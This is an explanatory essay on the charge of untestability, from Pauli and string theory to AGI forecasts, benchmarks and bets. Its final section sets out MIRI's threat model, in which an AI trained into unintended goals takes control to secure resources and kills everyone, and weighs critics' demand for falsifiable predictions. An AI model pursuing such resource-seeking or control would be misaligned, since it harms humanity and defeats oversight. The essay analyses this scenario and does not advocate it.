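# "Not even wrong": the charge of untestability, from Pauli to AI-risk theory

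## What Pauli said, and how it came to mean "untestable" (1950s to 2011)

"Not even wrong" is a dismissal of work so unscientific that nobody can show it to be false. Physicists attribute the phrase to Wolfgang Pauli (1900–1958), the Austrian-born theorist who discovered the exclusion principle and whose put-downs colleagues collected. Today it usually means, more narrowly, that a theory makes no prediction an observation could contradict. Peter Woit, of the mathematics department at Columbia University, made that use famous with a blog and a book against string theory, and critics have since applied the phrase to claims about artificial intelligence.

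### The remark and its sources

The story comes from Rudolf Peierls, a physicist who knew Pauli well. In Peierls's memoir *Wolfgang Ernst Pauli* (1960), a friend shows Pauli a paper by a young physicist. The friend suspects the paper is not much good but wants Pauli's view, and Pauli remarks sadly, "It is not even wrong." Peierls doesn't name the friend or the author, or give the paper's subject, so nobody can check what Pauli was complaining about.

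Peierls also tells of the Soviet physicist Lev Landau, who after a long argument in Zurich pleaded with Pauli to admit that not everything Landau had said was complete nonsense. Pauli replied that Landau's argument had been too confused for anyone to judge whether it was nonsense. "Not even wrong" was at first closer to an insult than to a specific criticism. Peierls granted that Pauli used such remarks to drive home valid criticism, but thought they were just as often unrelated to any specific point in the argument.

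By the 1990s physicists had lost track of where the phrase came from. In 1992 Leonard Finegold of Drexel University, who had heard that Pauli said it after a boring seminar, asked the readers of Physics Today for a definitive source. Peierls answered with a letter in the December 1992 issue. According to the letter, the words were "Das ist nicht einmal falsch", and Pauli said them about a young theoretician's paper after a colleague (Peierls believed it was Samuel Goudsmit) asked his opinion of it. A longer German version also circulates, "Das ist nicht nur nicht richtig, es ist nicht einmal falsch" ("That is not only not right, it is not even wrong"), but it appears in neither the memoir nor the letter.

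Woit collected some rival accounts in a blog post, *Who was "Not Even Wrong" first?* Jan Minkowski, a student in Zurich from 1946 to 1948, recalled Pauli smiling more and more broadly during a visitor's seminar and then saying it was "not even wrong". Woit suspects that both stories may be true, and that Peierls heard his secondhand. One reader of the post traced the phrase to a 1908 German work on mathematics teaching, which applied it to the worst answers pupils give. Another reported that Austrian schoolteachers still mark homework as right, wrong or not even wrong, so Pauli may have picked up the phrase at school, where it had nothing to do with experiments.

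### Too confused, or clear and out of reach

The phrase now covers two different complaints. One is that a statement is too confused to judge, which was Pauli's complaint in his reply to Landau. The other is that a statement is definite but no observation could count for or against it. MathWorld's entry *Not Even Wrong* combines the two, applying the phrase to a statement "not sufficiently well-defined or testable" to be judged true or false.

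Confused claims should be distinguished from clear but untestable ones because they need different fixes. A confused claim needs definitions, whereas an untestable one needs someone to derive an observable consequence from it or build an instrument that could observe one. As another reader of Woit's post pointed out, Pauli himself proposed the neutrino while believing that nobody could detect it. His proposal was clear, and experimenters detected the particle in 1956.

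Woit takes "not even wrong" to describe scientific claims that come with no way of deciding whether they are right, and he counts vagueness as one of several causes. He adds that such claims can have value, since most advances in mathematics and theoretical physics start out as unclear ideas.

### Popper's criterion

The untestability complaint owes its force to the philosopher Karl Popper, who made testability the mark of science in *Logik der Forschung* (1935). John Norton's *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience* (2025) traces Popper's reasoning back to David Hume's argument that no run of past observations can justify a general law without circular reasoning. Popper accepted this and looked for a scientific method that did not infer laws from observations. In his method, a scientist conjectures a theory, derives a prediction, tests it, and drops the conjecture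 if the prediction fails. A theory whose prediction succeeds is "corroborated", which for Popper meant only that it had passed the test. Observation enters this method only at the step where a prediction can fail, so a theory has to be falsifiable, meaning that it must rule out some possible observation.

Whether a claim is falsifiable depends a good deal on its logical form. Norton gives the example of a universal claim, "All electrons are spin one half" (spin is a fixed quantum property of a particle), which a single electron with some other spin would refute. Its negation is the existential claim that there is an electron which is not spin one half. Finding one such electron would prove this claim, but no failed search can refute it, because nobody can check every electron. Popper's criterion therefore counts the first claim as scientific but not its negation. The logician Carl Hempel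 raised this kind of objection to the criterion in the twentieth century.

An existential claim can become falsifiable if it specifies where and when to look. Astronomers once explained an oddity in Mercury's motion by proposing an unseen planet, Vulcan, and computing its mass and orbit. They abandoned the idea when Vulcan failed to appear at the predicted times. No such failure can refute the looser claim that Newton's theory can somehow account for Mercury's motion, because there might always be an explanation that nobody has tried.

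"Untestable" is ambiguous too. A claim is untestable in principle if no possible observation would count against it. Norton's examples are parallel universes that never affect ours, and an era before a true singularity at the big bang, from which no information could reach us. A claim is untestable in practice if such an observation is possible but nobody can make it now, or make it safely. Atomism was untestable in practice for most of its history, because its proponents held that atoms were far too small to discern. Norton thinks this was a proper concern, but that it would have been clumsy to class atomism with the spirits of séances.

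Norton's main objection to the falsifiability criterion is that bad theories meet it too easily. Nineteenth-century flat-earthers drew the world as a disc with the North Pole at its centre. On such a map, the distance between the southern tips of Africa and South America must be far greater than on a globe, which any navigator could check. The theory was therefore falsifiable, but it was still crank science because centuries of evidence already contradicted it. Dowsing is also falsifiable, and a German ministry paid for a test of 500 dowsers in 1986. These theories lack supporting evidence, and asking whether they make testable predictions does not reveal that.

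Critics can also contradict themselves by calling a claim untestable and then arguing that it has been refuted. In 1999 the US National Academy of Sciences declared that creation science "cannot be meaningfully tested". Creationists replied by proposing a test, which was to describe a realistic evolutionary pathway to the rotating motor of bacterial flagella. In 2008 the Academy described one. Norton finds this answer effective, but points out that it abandoned the original complaint, since the Academy was now falsifying what it had called untestable.

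Norton still sees some use in the criterion, because unfalsifiability can be a symptom of other problems. An unfalsifiable theory may be so far removed from experience that no evidence bears on it, or its defenders may be explaining away each refutation as it arrives. String theory is suspected of both.

### Woit's case against string theory

String theory replaces point-like particles with tiny strings whose different modes of vibration correspond to different particles. It appeals to physicists because gravity follows from its equations, so it might offer a way to reconcile Einstein's theory of gravity with quantum mechanics. The theory requires ten dimensions of spacetime, six of which must be curled up too small to see. Physicists applied Pauli's phrase to it early on. In 1986, Sheldon Glashow and Paul Ginsparg wrote that superstring theory might be the sort of thing Pauli had in mind,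 unless someone found an approximation scheme that would extract testable information from it.

Fifteen years later, Woit (2001), in *String Theory*, argued that nobody had. The theory's distinctive effects would appear at the Planck scale, at energies about a million billion times those of the largest collider. That puts them out of reach in practice, but Woit's charge was that better equipment would not help. Even if someone worked out how to build a Planck-scale accelerator, he wrote, string theorists could offer only "qualitative guesses" about what it would show. In his view, no conceivable experimental result could falsify the theory as it stood, and he doubted that any theoretical development could either.

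His reason was that there was no complete theory from which to derive a prediction, which brings back the complaint about confusion. Theorists had only a series of approximations that does not converge. They conjectured that it approximated a deeper theory, which they called M-theory, but nobody had written that theory down. Woit recalled another of Pauli's jokes, made when Werner Heisenberg claimed a unified theory that lacked only some details. Pauli sent friends a postcard with a blank rectangle on it, to show that he could paint like Titian, with only the technical details missing.

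Woit did allow that string theory makes one prediction, which is that the cosmological constant, the energy of empty space, should "probably" be at least 55 orders of magnitude above the experimental bounds. Taken at face value, this refutes the theory, but the "probably" leaves room for it to be true. The mismatch is also weak evidence against string theory in particular. The string theorist Aaron Bergman noted in his review of *Not Even Wrong* that it is even worse in models without supersymmetry (a symmetry pairing each known particle with a heavier partner), and the standard model of particle physics is one of those.

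The magazine version of the paper, *Is String Theory Even Wrong?* (American Scientist, 2002), drew an overwhelming response, according to Karen Schrock, who interviewed Woit for Scienceline. Woit started the blog in 2004 and published the book *Not Even Wrong* in 2006. By then critics had another objection, based on what is known as the landscape, string theory's enormous number of solutions, each with its own particles and forces. Bergman thought it too early to despair, but warned that with so many solutions the theory might fit any experimental result, making it useless rather than wrong.

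Woit's claims do well by his own standard of testability, since one definite prediction would refute "String theory makes no predictions". Bergman offered a possible counterexample to the stronger claim that no experiment could count against the theory. Some string theorists had begun to conjecture that certain kinds of quantum theory can never arise from strings. If they are right and our world is of a forbidden kind, string theory is false. This test depends on the conjecture, but it does cast doubt on the claim that string theory is untestable in principle. Bergman conceded the weaker claim, saying the best argument against string theory was that in thirty years it had "yet to predict a single thing about our world".

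### Hints, delays and indirect support

Carlo Rovelli, who works on a rival approach called loop quantum gravity, made a different complaint in *A critical look at strings* (2011). String theory had produced plenty of predictions, he wrote, such as changes to gravity at short distances, black holes at CERN and supersymmetric particles at low energy, but observations had so far gone against all of them. These predictions had been "only hints of possibilities", effects that the theory allows but does not require, so their absence did not refute it.

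Failing to find something that a theory makes more likely is still evidence against the theory, and a likelihood ratio measures how strong that evidence is. The ratio is the probability of an observation if one theory is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new particle has a 30 per cent chance of turning up at a collider if string theory is true, and a 10 per cent chance if a rival is true. Finding the particle favours string theory by 3 to 1. Not finding it has a probability of 0.7 if string theory is true and 0.9 if the rival is, a ratio of about 0.78, which is mild evidence against string theory. Someone who would count finding the particle as support therefore can't treat a failure to find it as neutral. A long run of such failures adds up, even if no single one is decisive.

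Rovelli admitted that loop quantum gravity was "in no better shape" on verifiable predictions, and said that his condemnation applied equally to every other approach to the problem. The closest thing to a success he knew of was the poset approach, a small programme that indicated the right order of magnitude for the cosmological constant before anyone had measured it. Michael Duff (2011), in *String and M-theory*, made the same point less politely. He had read all of *The Trouble with Physics*, Lee Smolin's attack on string theory, looking for a falsifiable prediction from the alternatives it recommends, and found only hints, promises and suggestions.

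Duff conceded that string theory could not yet make a falsifiable prediction, but he argued that theories need time. Physicists in the 1780s had already reasoned that a body could be so dense that light would not escape it, and observational evidence for black holes began to accumulate only in the 1970s. Quantum entanglement is the closer parallel, because at first nobody had derived a testable consequence from it, and Woit said the same of string theory. Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen set out the puzzle in 1935, John Bell derived a testable consequence in 1964, and Alain Aspect ran the experiment in 1982.

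These cases refute the idea that a theory without a test is not science. They are weaker evidence that string theory will succeed, because Duff picked ideas that succeeded, and a fair sample would include ideas that waited just as long and failed. "It needs more time" is also an existential claim. It means that a test will exist at some future date, and no delay can refute it because the date is left open.

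In *Mirror Symmetry and Other Miracles in Superstring Theory*, the philosopher Dean Rickles (2010) accepted that string theory had no novel predictions that an experiment could test, but pointed out that it did have novel mathematical ones. A novel prediction follows from one theory and not from its rivals, and is made before the result is known. According to a conjecture called mirror symmetry, two curled-up spaces with quite different shapes can yield identical string physics, so a hard calculation on one becomes an easy one on the other. Philip Candelas and colleagues used this to count the curves of each degree on a certain geometric space. Mathematicians already knew the counts for degrees one and two, 2,875 and 609,250, but were still working on degree three. The string method gave 317,206,375, which was correct. Rickles argued that such success would be surprising if the theory behind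 it were on the wrong track altogether.

The number of curves would be 317,206,375 even in a universe without strings. The result is therefore good evidence that the mathematics is consistent, but its likelihood ratio on whether strings exist must be close to 1. Smolin gave a historical counterexample. Lord Kelvin's theory that atoms are knots in the ether led to the mathematics of knots, but atoms are not knots. Rickles replied that, in the absence of a better theory or contrary evidence, knot theory should have given people some reason to believe Kelvin. He also agreed that mathematical fertility is weaker evidence than a good experiment.

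None of this persuaded Woit. More than a decade after the book, he told Scientific American, in *Why String Theory Is Still Not Even Wrong*, that the theory's problems had become more severe. He still writes the blog, and his 2026 posts on AI are about the mathematics and physics that AI systems produce, including OpenAI's Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills results, rather than the dangers of AI.

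## Superintelligence and AGI: called incoherent, then measured (2017 to 2026)

In a 2017 essay also called *Not Even Wrong*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans applied Pauli's phrase to the ways people dismiss and defend new technology. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) was an obvious target for the charge. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, though definitions differ. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Several well-known critics doubted that either term described anything a machine could be.

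### Too confused to be wrong

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog The Technium, that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. If there were one scale, zoologists could rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus on it, and they can't. A squirrel remembers where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in other ways. Kelly thinks of minds as bundles of many abilities, and expects machines to combine abilities in new ways rather than rank higher on a single scale.

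Minds can still be compared if intelligence has many dimensions. If one mind is better than another on every dimension anyone cares about, it is smarter however they weight them. Kelly denied that this would happen, because engineering always involves trade-offs, and predicted that "no one entity will do all we do better". A single machine that did would prove him wrong, so his essay makes a falsifiable prediction as well as a charge of meaninglessness. He also wrote that there was "zero evidence" of intelligence growing exponentially by any measure. The charge of meaninglessness and the complaint about evidence are hard to reconcile, much like the National Academy's two complaints about creation science. If nothing could count as growth in intelligence, it means little that nobody has observed any. Kelly may only have meant that the idea fails even on its believers' terms.

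The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017), in an essay on mistaken predictions about AI, objected instead to arguing about a technology so remote that nobody knows its limits. He accepted that AGI was possible in principle, and said he would never have gone into the field otherwise. He imagined handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton, who would watch it play films and do sums but have no idea what else it could do. Newton might suppose that it could run for ever or turn lead into gold. Brooks wrote that anything one says about such a distant technology "is no longer falsifiable, because it is magic". When he doubted that AGI was dangerous, people told him he didn't understand how powerful it would be, and no observation could settle that.

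This complaint is fair against claims of unlimited power but weaker against definite claims. Newton's ignorance would lead him both to credit the phone with powers it lacks and to doubt powers it has. Brooks also wondered whether Newton would guess that the phone could reach people anywhere in the world, which sounds as magical as making gold but is true. People who don't know a technology's limits also can't say what it will never do. Brooks's argument was stronger when he named something to look for. He noted that no program in 2017 could understand a one-page program as well as a student one month into a first programming course.

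### What would count as superintelligence

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the charge of incoherence in two exchanges with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In the first, Aaronson's *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), Pinker called the concept of general intelligence meaningless. He found most accounts of AGI either circular ("smarter than humans in every way") or mystical, and preferred to define intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. He argued that the same basketball strategy is intelligent for a team trying to win and stupid for a team trying to lose, so there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He expected no superintelligence, "just better and better gadgets".

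Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of superintelligence, but he described something that almost anyone would call superintelligent, an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics that Einstein had in 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. The real Einstein took until 1915, and a thousandth of eleven years is four days. If thinking is a kind of computation, a simulation of Einstein's brain would be such a machine, and whether anyone can build one is a question of engineering rather than philosophy.

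Pinker replied that Einstein was often wrong, for instance about quantum physics, and that a machine repeating his mistakes at high speed might not deserve to be called superintelligent. He added that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so a thousandfold faster search hardly helps, and that experiments would still take as long as they do now. Aaronson answered the point about search by saying that his imaginary machine starts with Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts and only then gets faster. The point about experiments is harder to answer, but while the time they take would limit what a fast thinker could achieve, it doesn't show that the concept of superintelligence is confused.

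Much of the disagreement turned out to be about the word "incoherent". In Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker explained that people could define superintelligence and would recognise it if they saw it, just as they would recognise Superman. By "incoherent" he meant that nothing in the world corresponds to the concept, and that "we almost certainly will never, in fact, meet a real-life Superman". Aaronson calls a concept coherent if we could recognise an instance of it. By that standard a square circle is incoherent, but a perpetual motion machine is coherent even though it is impossible. Pinker's position had become a falsifiable prediction, since a single superintelligent machine would refute it.

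Aaronson's reply gives the word an observable meaning, but only in clear cases. The sped-up Einstein is sufficient for superintelligence, but Aaronson doesn't say what is necessary, so people could still disagree about a machine that was brilliant at mathematics and very bad at cooking. Pinker objected that "I'd recognise it" is a poor scientific standard, because it relies on a subjective judgement about a hypothetical case. The test would also be awkward to run, because someone would have to train the AI only on material from before 1905 to keep relativity out of its training data. "Superintelligence is possible" is also an existential claim with no date, so it could be clear and still be impossible to refute.

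### An AI that proves the Riemann hypothesis

A narrower claim of the same form is "an AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis", which no failed attempt could refute. The example goes back to a 2007 post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which expects superintelligence to cause human extinction by default. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that the points where a certain function equals zero all lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The positions of these points determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread.

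Such a failure came in August 2026. Anthropic had asked its model Claude to resolve the hypothesis, and Claude couldn't, though it produced a new result on a related problem. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that by October an AI had proved a weaker statement, which human experts then worked through. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis.

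The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. Lean's users certified it within about a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, explains why. The theorem in Alpöge's code matches the version of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted for Lean's mathematical library. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and several independent checking programs accepted the proof.

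Few people expected the proof. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson recounts that someone at a dinner the night before had asked him whether an AI proof was still several years away, and he answered that nobody should be sure of such things any more. A week earlier, forecasters still expected it in 2035, according to a comment by Yudkowsky in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

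The result confirms the existential claim, provided "an AI" includes an AI with expert help. Alpöge wrote that he had found the proof "working with Claude", in a statement quoted in Yates's *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026). In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, calls the result amazing. But he points out that Alpöge guided the work over several months, and he doubts that current AI could have managed alone. He concludes that AGI has not arrived, since AGI would not have needed the mathematician.

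Marcus is right that the credit is shared, but his test for AGI is stricter than the usual definition. Human mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years, so a machine that needs help proving it might still do most intellectual work as well as people can.

Some sceptics do keep changing the test. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) complained in September about people who ask to be woken when AI does some remarkable thing, and who pick another once it has. He recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment and solved Millennium Problems, seven famous mathematical problems that include the Riemann hypothesis. He doesn't name anyone who changed their test, and a new test is not always an evasion. Pinker had argued in 2022 that scientists need sharper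 tests as they learn more, and that they shouldn't be held to one benchmark forever. That is reasonable if the people who set the old test also change their minds somewhat when an AI passes it.

### Time horizons and unfamiliar games

Benchmarks allow more gradual comparisons than a single famous proof. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates how long skilled people take to complete each of a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) puts the doubling time of this horizon at about 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

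Kelly had looked for a measure of AI's output that doubled at regular intervals and found none, but the time horizon is such a measure. The models are also far beyond Brooks's first-month programming student. But a model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half the tasks of that length. The figure also comes from tasks with checkable answers, which a lot of work lacks. METR also finds improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but skill at software is only one of Kelly's many dimensions.

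ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tests how well a system copes with the unfamiliar. The player enters a game-like environment without instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. At launch, people could solve every environment, but the leading models scored under 1 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard test setup and 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, in runs that ARC Prize verified. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

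Neither test can show whether AGI has arrived, because no agreed definition of AGI includes a score on either. It is also unclear which of Astra's two scores should count, since the difference comes from the test setup rather than the model. Someone who thinks AGI is already here and someone who thinks it is decades away can both accept every figure. To make their views testable, they would need to say beforehand what score, on what setup, would change their minds.

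### Bets and scorecards

In 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave odds on an AI performing at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. Christiano, who expected AI to improve along fairly smooth trends, put the chance at 8 per cent, while Yudkowsky, who expected more abrupt jumps, put it at more than 16 per cent. One reader of Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, thought Christiano's view useless, because after any event someone can find a measure on which progress looks like a straight line. A dated forecast avoids that problem because it is made before the event.

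In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had scored 35 points out of 42 on that year's problems, enough for gold. Yudkowsky won, but if his figure is taken as 16 per cent, the result favours his forecast by a likelihood ratio of only 2. Both men had thought it unlikely. Christiano had also given a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and neither model did. The outcome supports Yudkowsky on the speed of progress more than on how it would come about. Aaronson, in *On being wrong about AI*, recalls that Yudkowsky seemed to expect someone to discover a revolutionary "key" to AI, whereas the advances came from making neural networks bigger.

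Aaronson is harder on himself. In 2009 he told Yudkowsky that, for all he knew, superhuman AI was thousands of years away. He thought he was being as uncertain as possible, but he now says he demanded proof from people who predicted dramatic change and not from people who predicted none. His statement was also impossible to refute, because it was compatible with superhuman AI arriving the following week.

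Brooks took more of a risk by publishing a long list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and spaceflight on 1 January 2018, and he has marked them every year since. Most say that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, so they would be falsified if it happened sooner. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) judged seven more of them ahead of time. Six were "no earlier than" predictions for 2027 or 2028, and he argued that it was already too late for any of them to fail. The seventh was that regular tourist flights to the edge of space would be running by 2026, and he conceded that he had been too optimistic.

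Brooks marks his predictions mostly fairly, but the results depend on definitions. He had predicted that driverless taxis would not serve 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Waymo, the largest operator, served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. Brooks made this test harder for himself by agreeing to count cars that remote staff can direct. He had also predicted that no driverless taxi in a major US city would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo appears to offer this already, but Brooks says its taxis only look like what he said would take longer. He still claims accuracy in such cases because cars with remote helpers are not what people were promising in 2018. He would have avoided the problem by defining "driverless" at the start. The list is also mainly about machines in the physical world,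 so its successes are weak evidence about mathematics or software.

Marcus has a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. At the end of 2024 they agreed on ten tasks, including writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and converting published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. At those stakes Brundage needs a 91 per cent chance of winning to break even, so Marcus could sensibly take the bet even if he thought AI would probably succeed. Similarly, when Marcus and Alexander offered bets in 2022 on what AI would do by 2030, Aaronson noticed that their probabilities differed much less than their rhetoric suggested.

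### A forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has made a bolder claim with the same deadline. According to its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the contributors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

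The outcome will test this prediction, though a miss would be weaker evidence than a hit. Suppose one forecaster gives 65 per cent to AI beating the experts by the deadline, and an imaginary sceptic gives it 5 per cent. A hit would favour the forecaster by 13 to 1, while a miss would favour the sceptic by only about 2.7 to 1 (0.95 to 0.35). The exception for a slowdown also leaves some room to excuse a miss, unless the group says in advance how much of a slowdown would be substantial.

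Even if all these forecasts came true, they would not yet show what aims AIs will have. Yudkowsky, in the comment that Mowshowitz quotes, likens the Riemann proof to a private company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which is not yet deadly but is a sign that something deadly could follow soon. The proof is good evidence that AI is becoming more capable. It doesn't help decide whether a very capable AI would have aims that its makers never intended, because people on both sides of that question can expect the same proofs and test scores.

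## Must a theory of extinction predict anything before the end? (2021 to 2024)

MIRI expects a very capable AI to have aims that its makers never intended, and to kill everyone in pursuing them. In 2024 MIRI wrote that alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent this. That May, it announced that it aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, because it believed nothing less would save humanity. Critics replied that a theory with such drastic implications should have predicted something unusual by now.

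### The argument and the complaint

MIRI's argument comes in many versions, but the main line runs roughly like this:

1. Unless governments stop them, companies will build AI far more intelligent than people.
2. An AI that can solve hard, unfamiliar problems will pursue goals. It will predict the results of its actions, choose the ones that lead where it wants to go, and look for ways around obstacles.
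3. Nobody knows how to give an AI exactly the goals its makers intend, so training will leave it with different ones.
4. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to interfere, so the AI will have a reason to take control.
5. A superintelligence would win that conflict, and people would not survive it.

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, commented on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, the post that announced the shutdown objective. He wrote that MIRI's theories appeared unfalsifiable because MIRI rarely made novel predictions about what would happen before the end. He put the chance of doom this century below 20 per cent, and believed that several people at MIRI put it above 80 per cent unless the world pauses AI. He argued that a model good enough to support such sweeping claims should also yield predictions about earlier AI, which other people could use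 to check the model. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu later developed the complaint into an essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025).

A commenter called 1a3orn had been blunter in *OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself*, a 2023 thread on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded. The commenter understood MIRI to be more than 99 per cent sure of doom because of a deep insight into intelligence that it found hard to communicate. 1a3orn argued that if this insight gave such a tight probability for the end, it should also give some tight predictions before then, and called their absence "an absolutely immense red flag".

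Some arithmetic strengthens the complaint. Suppose extinction requires all five steps, and each step is equally likely given the ones before it. An 80 per cent chance of extinction then requires about a 96 per cent chance at each step, and a 99 per cent chance of extinction requires about 99.8 per cent at each. Anyone that sure of how goals form in trained minds has presumably learned something other researchers don't know, and should be able to apply it to existing AIs. One commenter replied to Barnett that Soares's case doesn't need every step, because Soares sees several separate routes to doom. Having several routes would justify a high probability with less certainty about each one. It also gives critics more to refute, though they could still work through the routes one at a time if someone listed them.

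1a3orn compared predicting AI doom to predicting an asteroid strike. We would want to know where in the sky to look for the asteroid before moving society into underground bunkers. The comparison is fair as long as we ask only for predictions the theory should be able to make. As another commenter pointed out under Barnett's complaint, knowing how something ends doesn't let you predict everything that comes earlier, but it usually lets you predict some things specific to the theory. An astronomer needs to know the asteroid's path but not its colour. Similarly, MIRI doesn't have to know which company will build superintelligence or when, but it should be able to predict something about the goals that training produces.

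### Yudkowsky's own standard

The complaint is awkward for Yudkowsky because he taught a community to make it. *Making beliefs pay rent (in anticipated experiences)* (Yudkowsky, 2007) opens with two people arguing over whether a tree makes a sound when it falls in an empty forest. They would expect to see and hear the same things if they walked in together, so they are only arguing about a word. Yudkowsky concluded that people should judge a belief by the experiences it leads them to expect, and discard it if there aren't any.

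Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, held Yudkowsky to a similar standard in September 2021, in a conversation that MIRI later published. They were discussing expected utility theory, which underlies the second step of MIRI's argument. According to the theory, a rational agent multiplies how much it wants each outcome by how likely an action is to produce it, adds up the results for each action, and picks the action with the highest total. Ngo asked what successful predictions anyone had made with the theory.

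Yudkowsky said expected utility theory had made few new predictions, because people had already made its predictions by common sense. He compared it to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people enjoy sex. That impresses nobody because everyone already knew it, but without evolution organisms would have no reason to want sex rather than to roll down hills. Expected utility theory likewise predicts that people want some things more than others, and that they will look for ways around a regulation that stops them from making money. Ngo agreed that a theory gets credit for fitting old data, but he worried that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits what they already know. He thought falsifiable predictions were almost the only reliable protection against this. Yudkowsky replied that he would love detailed advance predictions, and that he would also like ten billion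 dollars. He said there were only two examples of general intelligence-like processes to learn from, natural selection and humans, and he saw no point in giving up on reasoning about them.

He is right that old observations count, since a likelihood ratio doesn't depend on when an observation was made. But the facts he cited do little to support MIRI's view over its critics' views, because the critics also believe that people want things and get around regulations. Those facts support the second step, that capable minds pursue goals, but have almost no bearing on the third, that training will produce the wrong goals.

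Yudkowsky did predict that if someone trains a large neural network until it solves lots of novel problems, it will tend to weigh outcomes and divide its resources between competing plans accordingly. He also told Ngo that "There is something forbidden in my model that is not forbidden in yours", because Ngo left more room for capable AI that doesn't choose its actions by their consequences. So the theory does rule something out, but the prediction doesn't help to distinguish an AI that plans this way towards goals its makers intended from one that plans towards goals they didn't.

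Ngo later explained that he was less worried about the theory being false than about it being too vague to be false. He wrote that most attempts to unify phenomena from many fields are "not even wrong" because they are incoherent or underspecified, and that expected utility theory is well defined only in limited, artificial settings. Advance predictions would help him tell a precise idea from an evocative metaphor. Yudkowsky thought he was asking for the wrong kind of evidence. He argued that people don't require calculus to discover a planet before they accept it; they check whether the planets move as a particular piece of calculus describes. Ngo answered that calculus is clear enough for anyone to check the fit, whereas he couldn't tell what Yudkowsky's abstraction ruled out, which is the same complaint Pauli made to Landau.

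In a further conversation with Yudkowsky, published in February 2022, Ngo asked him whether he had made any predictions between 2008 and 2015 about what AI would be able to do before AGI. Yudkowsky said that none especially came to mind, and that his model wasn't supposed to produce them except in rare flashes. But he accepted that the language model GPT-3 was some evidence for the views of Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, because Amodei had made something like an advance prediction of it. Yudkowsky also said he expected AI to have little effect on GDP until it was powerful enough to bypass the human economy altogether. That is a definite prediction about the time before the end, but like the forecasts of AI's abilities, it doesn't bear on AI's aims.

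### Endpoints and paths

Yudkowsky answers the charge of unfalsifiability by arguing that endpoints can be easier to predict than the points in between. Barnett called this a cop-out, because it reverses the usual pattern in forecasting. Other commenters on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* offered counterexamples. Chemists can often predict what a reaction will settle into even when they can barely observe the unstable stages on the way. Nobody knows when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly have done so within an hour. People who play chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, can't predict its moves but can be confident it will win.

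The examples show that a forecast needn't get worse with distance. The atom is the closest parallel, because decay, like extinction, happens once and can't be undone, so the chance that it has happened can only rise with time. But physicists know the half-life from watching other atoms, so they can predict that about half of a large sample will decay in the first minute. Stockfish has a long record of games. In each case people are confident about the endpoint because they have seen similar endpoints before, but nobody has seen a superintelligence take over a world.

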